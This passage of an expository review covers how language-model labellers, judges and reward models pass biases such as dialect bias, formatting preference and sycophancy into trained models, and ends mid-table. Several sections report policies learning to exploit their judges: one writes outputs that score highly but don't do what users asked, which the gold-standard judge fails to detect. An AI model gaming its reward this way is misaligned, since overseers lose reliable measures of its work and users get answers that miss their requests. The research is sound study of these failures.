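If the fine-tuning data has the most influence on a classifier's stereotypes, a developer who has a language model write that data gives the model's stereotypes another way into the classifier. The classifier learns them as evidence, from labels the language model produced when prompted.

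### Classifiers trained on model-written labels

Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tested whether language models' stereotypes reach classifiers trained on their labels. They had models including GPT-4 and Llama 3 label seven hate-speech datasets, then trained classifiers on the labels for each dataset. The classifiers put tweets in African American English into categories such as "hate" and "abuse" more often than tweets in Standard American English. They also had a higher false positive rate on the African American English tweets, meaning that they flagged a larger share of the harmless ones. This is stronger evidence of bias than the first result, which could partly reflect differences in what the tweets said.

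One would expect this pattern when a supervisor mislabels harmless posts in one dialect, but it doesn't show that people would have labelled them better. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* had already reported the same skew in 2019, in classifiers trained on each of five existing Twitter datasets. Sap and colleagues studied human annotation the same year and found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to call African American tweets offensive as other tweets.

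One remedy for dialect bias affected people and language models differently. Sap and colleagues found that annotators were less likely to label a tweet offensive when told it was in African American English. But when Okpala and Cheng put the dialect into language models' prompts, the models gave the African American tweets negative labels more often. Developers can't assume that an instruction that makes people fairer will also make a supervising model fairer.

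Efforts to correct a supervisor's biases may also fix only the ones people usually test for. In Törnberg's experiments, all 19 models rated people with Black or Arab names as slightly more employable than identically described people with White names. But they rated the writer of a text in African American English as about 30 percentage points less employable on average. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) found a similar contrast in hate-speech detection. Dialect that hinted at a speaker's ethnicity changed four models' answers more often than an explicit mention did, although larger models were more robust.

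Developers can also reduce bias when they train the classifier. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) used adversarial training, which rewards a classifier for detecting toxic language and penalises it for relying on signs of dialect. This substantially reduced false positives on African American English, with little effect on overall performance. Their classifier learned from human labels, but the method can also be applied to labels from a language model.

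### Reward models and dialect

*Rejected Dialects* (2025) tested 17 reward models for bias against African American English, which it calls African American Language. The researchers took a standard set of prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, and used software to rewrite the prompts and replies in the dialect. The software applies ten rules for grammar and ten for spelling that reflects pronunciation. Speakers of the dialect had checked the rules.

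All 17 reward models chose the better reply less often after the rewriting. Accuracy fell by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for twelve of the models. One prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. In mainstream English, a reward model correctly preferred the reply that refused, but in the rewritten version it preferred the one that gave "1234" as the PIN.

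The reward models also gave lower scores to the rewritten replies. Effect sizes ranged from 0.44 to 1.03, where 1 means an average difference of one standard deviation between the two versions. But results were mixed on pairs written by people, which were mostly social media posts. Six reward models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the African American one higher, and two showed no clear difference. The low scores on rewritten text may therefore be partly a penalty for awkward machine translation. The human-written pairs are also an imperfect test, because they had no prompts and didn't resemble the replies that reward models usually score.

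Even when the user's prompt was in African American English, every reward model preferred a reply in mainstream English, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85. This may not go against users' wishes. *Rejected Dialects* cites a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. The loss of accuracy is a clearer harm, because a user who asks for medical advice needs the better answer, whichever dialect it is in.

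The cause could be pretraining, the preference data or both. The preference datasets contain little African American English, which may explain part of the lost accuracy, but the researchers didn't test reward models that differed only in their pretraining.

### Students that answer "unknown"

Stereotypes could also reach small language models that learn from a larger model's answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such a model can become a caricature of the larger one, because generated text overrepresents majority views and each round of training adds to the distortion. The paper doesn't test this.

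Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, shows that bias scores can easily mislead. Many tests ask questions that the text can't answer, such as whether a student or a pensioner at a cash machine forgot a PIN. The right answer is "unknown", so a student model that chooses "unknown" too often will look less biased, even on questions where the text does give the answer. One student model picked a person on only 60% of those questions, compared with 99% before its training. Its stereotyping seemed to have fallen by 20 percentage points, but the fall was less than five points among the questions where it picked a person.

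Studies can also overestimate how much bias a student model inherits, because rerunning a model with different random choices changed as many as 27% of its "unknown" answers to stereotyped ones. After allowing for this, Rath found that students trained on a larger model's answers lost a few more of their correct "unknown" answers than students trained on human-written ones. The difference disappeared when the original model's own answers were unstable. The affected questions accounted for only about 2% of the stereotyped answers that students gave when they could reply freely.

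### False beliefs and true statistics

A stereotype can be a false belief about a group or a true statistic that it would be unfair to use. Emotion detection gives an example of a false belief. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) collected judgements of emotion in 875 tweets. For tweets with many features of African American English, it used only the judgements of African American annotators fluent in the dialect. Models wrongly detected anger more often in that dialect than in general American English. The remedy is better evidence, such as labels from people who understand the dialect, which should make the model fairer and more accurate.

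Some biased judgements rest on true statistics, and better evidence won't remove them. If most nurses are women, then "she" in an ambiguous sentence about a carpenter and a nurse probably means the nurse, and more data will confirm it. Much of the bias that Sivakumar and colleagues measured is of this kind. With a plain prompt, the smaller Llama 3 had an average bias of 49 points on ambiguous sentences, but only 7 on sentences where grammar settles the answer and following the stereotype is a mistake. They count any difference between the sexes as bias. Someone who wants the most likely answer might disagree about the ambiguous sentences, though the model could also answer "unknown". A judgement can also combine a true statistic with an error, as when a model treats a trade that is 80% male as almost entirely male.

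Decisions about people often rely on true statistics. *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou, 2026) tested language models on records of 471 homeless people in contact with an outreach charity. The models had to predict the best housing each person would reach by 2021, from remaining on the street to a permanent home with support. The strongest predictor was the best housing the person had reached before 2019, and the researchers tested the effect of emphasising it in the prompt. Some versions of the prompt also included summaries of outreach workers' notes.

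Among people who had reached each kind of housing, the fairness measure compares how often the model correctly predicted that outcome for one group with how often it did so for everyone. The table shows the largest gap by race or sex.

| Model | Accuracy without → with emphasis | Largest gap without → with emphasis (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller Llama | 33% → 62% | 9 → 14 |
| Smaller Llama, with notes | 47% → 60% | 13 → 16 |
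| Larger Llama, fine-tuned | 70% → 70% | 21 → 16 |
| Larger Llama, fine-tuned, with notes | 69% → 69% | 10 → 47 |

Emphasising past housing widened the largest gap in three of the four cases and narrowed it in the other. Lee and colleagues suggest that past housing partly reflects unequal access, so relying on it can reinforce old discrimination. But the figures are very uncertain because the test set had about 71 people, or roughly six for each combination of race and housing outcome, so one person can change a group's rate by about 17 points. It is also unclear whether the language models caused the gaps, since a random forest trained on the same records had a largest gap of 17 points.

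Past housing does help predict future housing, so correcting the records wouldn't settle whether to use it, which depends on the purpose. A charity that used the prediction to give places to the people most likely to succeed would favour those who had been housed before, but one that used it to find people who need extra help would favour those who hadn't.

One way to stop a downstream model from using a true statistic is to remove it from the training data. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universal Debiasing for Language Models-based Tabular Data Generation*, do this for language models that write artificial tables of people. They divide the columns into protected ones such as sex and race, advantaged ones such as income and education, and the rest. They then adjust the generator to minimise

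dependence between protected and advantaged columns + β × distance from the original generator

Mutual information measures the dependence, and it is zero when people's sex and race do not help predict their income or education. A larger β keeps the table closer to the original data and leaves more of the bias in place.

Li and colleagues' simpler method blends each group's own distribution with the overall one. Suppose 60% of the men and 30% of the women in a generated table have high incomes, with equal numbers of each, so the overall figure is 45%. Weighting each sex's own figure and the overall figure equally gives 52.5% for men and 37.5% for women. Putting all the weight on the overall figure gives 45% for both. Li and colleagues prove that, with β set to 1, the sum of the remaining dependence and the distance from the original generator never exceeds the initial dependence.

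Earlier methods protected one pair of columns at a time, such as income and sex, and needed retraining for each new pair. This method covers all the chosen pairs at once, but it doesn't guarantee that a classifier trained on the table will treat the groups equally, because the remaining columns can still depend on both sex and income. If high earners work longer hours in the table, and men work longer hours than women at every income, a classifier that predicts income from hours will predict higher incomes for men.

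Removing the statistic also makes the table an inaccurate description of the world. An employer might reasonably train a screening tool on a table with no link between sex and income, but an economist who used that table to study the pay gap would find no gap.

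## What happens when a model's judgement becomes the training reward?

A classifier learns from a fixed set of labels, whereas a model that learns from rewards keeps writing new answers during training, gets a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scores well. If the judge overrates some kind of answer, the model tends to produce more of it, even if it was rare at the start.

### From comparisons to a trained model

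Take the shop that wants an assistant to reply politely to complaints. Its developers could follow the method that Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) describe in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, which has three stages:

1. A judge compares answers. The developers show a language model a complaint and two draft replies, ask it to reason about which is better, and record the probabilities it gives to "1" and "2". They then swap the drafts, ask again and average the results to reduce the order effect.
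2. A reward model learns the comparisons. It is usually another language model, and training adjusts its scores until the differences between them match the judge's probabilities.
3. The assistant trains on the scores. Researchers call the model at this stage the policy. It writes replies to new complaints, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more probable. A penalty grows as the policy moves away from its starting point.

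The usual link between scores and comparisons is

probability that the judge prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

so if the judge prefers A 62% of the time, A's score should be about 0.5 higher.

The penalty is there because the reward model makes mistakes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, says that without the penalty, the policy can collapse onto a narrow set of replies that exploit those mistakes.

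Some developers leave out the reward model and have the judge rate each reply from 1 to 10 during training. This avoids a problem with reward models, which are trained on the starting policy's replies and become less reliable as the policy's replies change.

### How AI feedback compared with human feedback

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced learning from AI feedback in 2022. They trained their reward model on a mixture of human and AI preferences and did not compare the two directly. In 2023, Lee and colleagues at Google made that comparison by training a small PaLM 2 model with each kind of feedback and asking people to judge the results.

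| What people judged | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance, and people had no clear preference when they compared the two trained models directly. Lee and colleagues estimated that the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Even with a judge the same size as the policy, people preferred the trained model's summaries 68% of the time. In one experiment the judge and the starting policy were the same model, and training still improved its replies.

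These results show that AI feedback could match human feedback on average, but they provide little evidence about particular biases. For example, if the judge and the human raters both like longer replies, a policy that learns to write at length will seem to have improved. Both kinds of training made replies longer, though the trained models still did better after an adjustment for length. A bias that affects only a few replies would hardly change the averages.

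### Why training enlarges a small bias

In the third stage, training tries to maximise

average reward − k × divergence from the starting policy

where k is the penalty weight. The divergence is the average, over the trained policy's replies, of log(new probability / starting probability). At the maximum, moving a little probability from one reply to another can't bring any further gain. This requires reward − k × log(new probability / starting probability) to be the same for every reply to a given prompt, which gives

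new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / k)

Suppose the judge slightly prefers bulleted lists, and picks the reply with a list 62% of the time when two replies are otherwise equally good. This corresponds to the reward model adding a bonus b of 0.5 to any reply with a list. Training then multiplies the odds of a list by exp(b/k), where k is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With k = 0.1, that is exp(5), or about 148. If 10% of the assistant's replies contained lists before training, the odds rise from 1:9 to about 148:9, so about 94% will contain lists afterwards.

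The table shows the share of replies with lists after training, starting from 10%.

| Penalty weight (k) | Bonus of 0.1 | Bonus of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 23% | 94% |
| 0.05 | 45% | over 99% |

The reward and the penalty weight affect the result only through their ratio, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving k. The result also depends on the starting share. With b = 0.5 and k = 0.1, a kind of reply that starts as one in a thousand grows to only 13%. Real differences in quality can offset a bias. If lists made the replies worse, and the reward model subtracted 0.3 for that, the net bonus would be 0.2 and the share of lists would rise to 45% instead of 94%.

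In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the same formula to study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the replies that agreed had the higher average score.

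They then drew several replies to each question from an ordinary model and kept the one with the highest score, which is another way of optimising for a reward. Drawing more replies made the chosen one more likely to agree with the user on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less likely on the others. Optimisation can therefore strengthen a preference for the truth as well as a bias. But average scores don't always predict the effect of strong optimisation, because it can favour a few agreeing replies with very high scores even when most agreeing replies score low.

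The formula assumes that the reward is fixed, the policy can take on any set of probabilities, and training reaches the exact maximum. Real training methods only approximate these conditions. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) points out that the reward model has to score replies increasingly unlike those it learned from, and that developers estimate the penalty from samples and cap extreme values. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) traces a small bias in human raters through the same stages and concludes that nobody has yet measured how large the effect is in real systems. The direction of the change is therefore better supported than an exact figure like 94%.

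### A taste for lists and bold text

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 does favour lists and other formatting when used as a judge. The paper compared replies containing one kind of formatting with copies that had it removed. With ties counted as half a win, GPT-4 preferred the version with bold text in about 90% of comparisons, the one with emojis in 87% and the one with a list in 76%. In the datasets the paper examined, people also tended to choose replies with lists and bold text, but usually less strongly than GPT-4, and they did not share its preference for emojis.

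Zhang and colleagues then measured how much data it takes to bias a reward model toward lists or bold text. They removed every example with this formatting from a dataset of GPT-4 preferences, then added a few pairs in which the preferred reply had the formatting and the other was the same reply without it. The table shows how often the resulting reward models preferred the formatted version of a reply, where 50% would mean no bias.

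| Training data | Bold text | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| Formatted examples removed | 57.5% | 51% |
| Plus 0.14% biased pairs | 61% | 71.5% |
| Plus 0.7% biased pairs | 88% | 77.5% |
| Formatted examples left in, nothing added | 89% | 92.5% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500. So few may have been enough because they were the only evidence the reward model had about the formatting. The last row is more worrying for ordinary practice because nobody had tampered with that data. GPT-4 had labelled it after rating each reply for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and the reward model still learned to give higher scores to replies with lists and bold text.

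When Zhang and colleagues trained policies with the biased reward models, both kinds of formatting became more common. The increase was greater when the policy kept writing new replies for the reward model to score than when it learned from one fixed batch. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a policy can add formatting much more easily than it can improve the content of its replies. Deleting all the formatted examples was a poor solution because it removed 57% of the pairs and made the reward model worse at other judgements.

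Length follows a similar pattern. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) cites evidence that the longer reply is preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs in open datasets, and that reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and score. Some longer replies may be better, so the imbalance may not all be bias. But *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality reward models and still found problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence.

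### What a reward model keeps from pretraining

A reward model starts out as an ordinary language model, so it may keep some preferences from pretraining whatever comparisons it is later trained on. The tests with African American English couldn't show how much of the bias came from pretraining and how much from the comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) separated the two sources for a different kind of bias.

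One study examined ten leading reward models, six based on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma models. The researchers used 54 versions of a question about the best or worst thing in the world, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and ranked possible one-word answers by the scores the reward models gave them. They used a dictionary from psychology to sort the words into agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", which are about individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "family", which are about relationships.

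For the best thing, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were moderate (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations), and the Llama-based models favoured agency only relative to the Gemma-based ones. Their ten highest-scoring words included on average 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, compared with five and none for the Gemma-based models.

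The preference data doesn't seem to explain the difference. One developer had trained a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on the same comparisons. When the models scored answers to what the greatest thing ever is, the Llama-based model gave its top scores to variations of "Freedom" and the Gemma-based model to variations of "Love". Christian and colleagues then measured the probability that a small Llama and a small Gemma, neither trained as a reward model, assigned to the same words as answers. They found the same difference in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions.

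They also used the formula for the trained policy in reverse. If training had turned Gemma into Llama, the reward for each word would have been

implied reward = k × log(probability under Llama / probability under Gemma) + a constant

They weighted this so that words neither model would ever use didn't count. Among more than 85,000 words and word fragments, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second to last, ahead of a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and the gap generally grew with model size.

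Christian and colleagues trained reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both. With a dataset of about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third or so of training, and then stayed about the same. With another dataset, they varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000. More data reduced the gap, but overcoming most of it seemed to take about 100,000 pairs or more.

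In two other cases the gap remained:

- A reward model based on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, preferred communion words even more than the Gemma-based one. Its difference from the Llama-based model persisted with 106,000 pairs. With the dataset of 77,000 pairs, it did not narrow at all during training.
- Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models from other researchers still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method deliberately preserves the original model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its preferences.

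Pretraining seems to act here like a prior that the comparisons only partly override. This is probably because few comparisons bear on whether love is better than freedom, though Christian and colleagues did not test this explanation. Similarly, a toxicity classifier kept its old bias when its fine-tuning data never mentioned the groups concerned. Neither love nor freedom is the right answer. The problem is that the scores are meant to represent people's preferences but depend on which company's model the developer started from. The experiments mainly cover one-word answers and did not train any policies, so they don't show how much of the difference would reach an assistant's ordinary replies.

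### Which of a judge's errors reach new questions

A policy generalises from only some of its judge's mistakes. To find out which ones spread, Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two small models, one Llama and one Qwen, in a total of 814 runs. The models could answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if the judge rejected it, while "I don't know" scored 0.5. Answering therefore had a higher expected reward only when the chance of acceptance was above one half.

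A judge's mistakes about individual answers hardly spread to new questions. If a judge wrongly accepted an answer, the model tended to memorise it for that question. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only three points. The judge's knowledge hardly spread either. Even when the judge had the correct answers, training corrected only about one answer in a hundred on new questions.

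Judges' mistakes about a whole kind of question did spread to the models being trained. Yue and Vance had to make the judges strict, because at the normal setting they accepted so many answers that the models never learned to say "I don't know". In one case the judge accepted an answer only if it gave a probability above 98% that the answer was correct. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer only 96%. Among the 750 training questions, Llama correctly answered twelve about the capitals of former states, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers.

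After training, Llama answered "I don't know" to 98% of the new questions about former capitals that it had answered correctly before, including those of the Ottoman Empire and Yugoslavia. It still named the capitals of present-day countries. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so training had not erased this knowledge.

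Strictness alone explains part of this. Llama refused 50% of the former-capital questions when it was trained with correct grading plus enough random rejections to make it refuse equally often overall. Another experiment isolated the effect of the twelve answers by using a more lenient set of verdicts and changing only the verdicts on those twelve by hand. Llama refused 5% of the former-capital questions when all twelve were accepted and 90% when all were rejected.

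The trained models also exaggerated differences in how their judges treated different subjects. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The model trained with this judge refused 89% of the questions in the first group and 5% of those in the second.

The problem didn't show in the model's overall accuracy or overall refusal rate, because the model refused other kinds of question less often. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent it, because most of them judged the same answers doubtful. The models trained on that vote refused to answer 85% and 95% of the questions about former capitals that they could previously answer correctly.

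When a grader rewards a particular form of answer, the model carries that form over to new questions as easily as it does a rewarded subject. In all eight runs where the grader rewarded long answers, the model gave longer answers to new questions, as expected from the results on lists and bold text.

These experiments used small models, short answers and a choice between answering and declining. Yue and Vance tried once to find the same effect in a different task, about refusing requests, but the judges' rejections there didn't cluster in particular categories, so the result was inconclusive.

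### Correcting one bias at a time

Developers who know about a bias can try to remove it from the reward. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) replaced the single score with separate scores for 89 behaviours, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. The reward is a weighted sum of these scores, and a developer can inspect and change the weights. In their tests, ordinary reward models trained on preferences with a gender bias largely reproduced the bias, while those limited to the listed behaviours reproduced much less of it. Editing the reward model directly can also help. *BiasReducer* (2026) reports that this made the trained policies less wordy and less sycophantic.

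But removing one bias may make another worse, because training still increases whatever else the reward model overrates. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call this reward bias substitution in a paper of that name. They trained a small Llama model with a good public reward model and subtracted points for every hundred tokens (words or parts of words) in a reply. The replies became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered open-ended factual questions less accurately. The length penalty was responsible, because training without it left both confidence and accuracy roughly unchanged.

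A test on a fixed set of replies would miss a bias that has moved elsewhere, because the change appears only in what the policy writes after training. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can distinguish this from a real improvement, even if the tester knows the true quality of every reply. They reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning, and none reported the evidence needed to tell the two apart.

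### Judges that reason before they score

A judge that reasons about an answer before scoring it might be harder to exploit than one that gives a score immediately. To test this, researchers need to know how good the policy's answers really are, but people can't rate hundreds of thousands of them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, let one language model stand in for the truth. They chose gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the "gold standard" and did the following:

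1. The gold-standard model scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9.
2. Smaller judges from the Qwen3 family learned to reproduce those scores. Some gave a score at once, and others first learned to imitate the gold-standard model's written reasoning.
3. Three small policies trained on the smaller judges' scores.
4. The gold-standard model scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

A policy has learned to exploit its judge if its score from that judge rises while its gold-standard score falls. This happened with every judge that didn't reason. The policies came close to the maximum score from their own judges, but their gold-standard scores peaked and then dropped. A larger judge only delayed the drop, and a penalty for moving away from the starting policy didn't prevent it either.

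The policies trained with reasoning judges kept improving by the gold standard, and improved fastest after 700 to 1,000 training steps. The table compares these results with how closely each judge agreed with the gold-standard model on a fixed set of answers, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold standard | Policies ended with high gold-standard scores |
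|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| The same, with a written marking guide for each prompt | 89.7 | No |
| 8 billion, reasoning it developed by itself | 86.0 | No |
| 4 billion, reasoning copied from the gold standard | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8 billion, reasoning copied from the gold standard | 89.3 | Yes |

A judge's agreement with the gold standard on a fixed set of answers was a poor guide to how well it would work as a training reward. The judge with 4 billion parameters agreed with the gold standard less than the one with 14 billion, but policies trained with it ended with far higher scores. Judges that had learned from shorter reasoning were also easier to exploit.

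But when Liu and colleagues read the answers of the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge, they found that it had learned to produce a kind of output that judges rate highly even though it doesn't do what the user asked, rather than learning to write better answers. It did this consistently in the roughly 100 examples they checked. The gold-standard model also rated these outputs highly, and it still failed to detect the behaviour after they rewrote its instructions several times to warn about it.

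The approach even worked on a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares two models' answers, the Llama policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time in creative writing. This placed the 8-billion-parameter model above the much more capable Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. The other two policies did not do as well on the benchmark.

Copying the gold standard's reasoning may have helped the smaller judges recognise good answers, but it could also have given them the same weaknesses. In that case, a policy that learned to exploit the small judge could exploit the large one too. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because its measure of quality was a language model's judgement. All three judges gave the policy high marks, and the researchers discovered the problem only by reading its answers.

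## Does agreement, within one model or between several, show that a belief is right?

Developers who have no answer key for checking a supervisor's labels often look for agreement instead. They can compare the labels with one another, with the same model's answers on other tries, or with another model's labels. But models can agree because they share an error, not only because they are right.

### Labels that predict one another

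Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, labelled whole datasets using only this kind of agreement. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, looks for labels that a model can predict from one another and that don't contradict each other. The score of a set of labels is

score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − number of contradictions

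where α sets the balance between the two parts.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of opposite claims. One pair is about whether honesty or lying is more harmless, and the other is about whether writing correct code or cheating on its tests is more harmless. Only one claim in each pair can be true, which leaves four possible sets of labels. Two of these sets pair honesty with cheating, or lying with correct code, as the harmless options. They score badly because no single idea of harmlessness would predict such a mixture. The other two are coherent, but one treats lying and cheating as the harmless options. It scores lower than the other only because it doesn't fit what the model learned about the word "harmless" in pretraining.

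A real dataset has too many combinations to try, so the method searches step by step:

1. Give a few examples, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the labels so far.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent alternatives and keep the one with the best score.
4. Keep the new label if the total score rises. If the score falls, keep the label only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

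The search can revisit earlier labels, so it usually recovers from a bad start. Starting with eight wrong labels reduced the final accuracy only moderately.

The table shows how accurate Llama models were after training on labels from three sources. For chatbot replies, the first column is for models trained on labels from individual people, and the test compares their answers with the majority view of four people.

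| Task | Answer key or people | Model's own coherent labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Choosing the better of two chatbot replies | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

People scored only about 60% on the blog posts, so the method can bring out abilities that human labellers lack. Wen and colleagues also used it to get labels for 5,000 pairs of replies from a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a reward model on those labels, then used the reward model to train an assistant. On average, this assistant scored as well as one trained with a reward model based on Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. But the scores came from another Claude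 reward model, which could share some of the assistant's preferences.

One of Wen and colleagues' checks helps explain the good results. They took a set of correct labels and randomly changed some until the set was only as accurate as the coherent labels. Llama learned much less from this set. They suspect that the coherent labels better fit the model's existing understanding of the task. If so, the method makes a model's beliefs easier to use but can't correct them, because a consistent mistaken belief also produces labels that predict one another.

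Another task was impossible for the method by design. Somebody prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and the model has to judge which of two poems is better without being told this. Its labels agreed with that person's preferences no more often than guesses would. Searching for coherence can only bring out the standard for good poems that the model already has.

### Patterns that are easier to find than the truth

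The failure in the sun poems example is easy to explain, since nobody told the model what to look for. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where researchers prompt the model for the truth, but the data contains another pattern that it detects more easily.

Canavan and colleagues tested two families of methods on Llama 3.1 models, one based on prompts and the other on linear probes. In the most elaborate prompting method, bootstrapping, the model labels the data repeatedly, each time with its previous labels as examples. The researchers used this in place of internal coherence maximisation because its labels are about as accurate and take much less computation. Linear probes calculate a score for a claim from the numbers inside the model as it reads. Some are trained without labels, by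 finding a direction in those numbers that separates a claim from its denial. Others are trained on easy labelled statements, such as which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that they will also work on harder claims.

In one test, the model had to choose the more correct of two solutions to a maths problem. When the prompt added that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution lowered most methods' accuracy by less than five points, and changing the tense lowered it by less than two.

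A second test used political statements with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked which statements were factually correct, almost every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. Similarly, when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness in online comments, the labels from every method except bootstrapping matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness. Such labels can be perfectly consistent with one another, so checking their coherence would not reveal the error.

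Unbalanced data also caused problems. Canavan and colleagues tested methods for ranking command sequences from safe to malicious. They scored each method by the chance that it would put a random safe sequence and a random malicious one in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, as they would be in most real systems, no method that learned from those sequences scored above 0.75. The probe trained on easy number comparisons, which doesn't use those sequences, scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama but only 0.67 with the 8-billion one. On maths solutions, probes trained without labels did badly when every training solution was correct, but as well as usual or better when every one was wrong.

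The last test mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no right answer. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths and middling ones to the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the total variation in the scores came from the maths, which would be 50% if both had the same spread of scores. Every method without correct labels for the task stayed below 60%, including some that ranked the maths solutions well. A developer who kept only the confident labels would therefore keep many that had no basis.

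Two remedies sometimes helped, but neither worked reliably across the tests. The first was to combine many probes, which helps if at least some of them follow the truth. Combinations of one type of probe were the only method to favour accuracy over political leaning. The second was to add easy labelled examples to the unlabelled data.

Some of the datasets were artificial, and the study left out methods that fine-tune the model. On the other hand, the study gave the probes trained without labels an advantage. These probes don't show which end of their scale means "true", so Canavan and colleagues chose whichever end scored better. A developer without correct labels would have to guess.

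### Training on the majority answer

A model can also agree with itself across repeated tries, and a developer can train it on its most common answer. With reinforcement learning, the model answers each problem many times, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. The updated model then generates the answers that determine the next round of rewards.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to agree with the majority of its own 32 answers to each problem. On two sets of maths problems, it improved about as much on new tests as a model trained with correct answers. On a third set, with 17,398 problems, its performance peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, just as the share of answers that agreed with the majority jumped. The model had begun to write near-random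 text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which guarantees a unanimous vote.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a smaller Qwen model trained on science questions. In a question about preparing a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams. In another, about the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the right expression. But it gave 0 as the final answer to both and received the full reward.

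Less visible damage can occur long before such a collapse. Suppose a model gives the right answer to one problem 55% of the time and to another 45% of the time, and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise. By the formula for training with a reward, with a penalty weight of 0.5, the majority answer's share rises from 55% to 90% on both problems. The model is now right 90% of the time on the first problem and 10% on the second. If three-quarters of the problems resemble the first and the rest resemble the second, its average accuracy rises from 52.5% to 70%, although it has learned nothing new and gets much worse at a quarter of the problems.

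Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found this pattern by following individual problems through training. Across three models and two maths benchmarks, the models solved 44.5% of the problems both before and after training. They lost accuracy on 21.6% that they could solve at first, and learned to solve only 0.7% from scratch. The table gives the results on one benchmark, MATH-500.

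| Model | Accuracy before → after | Problems that got worse | Problems newly learned |
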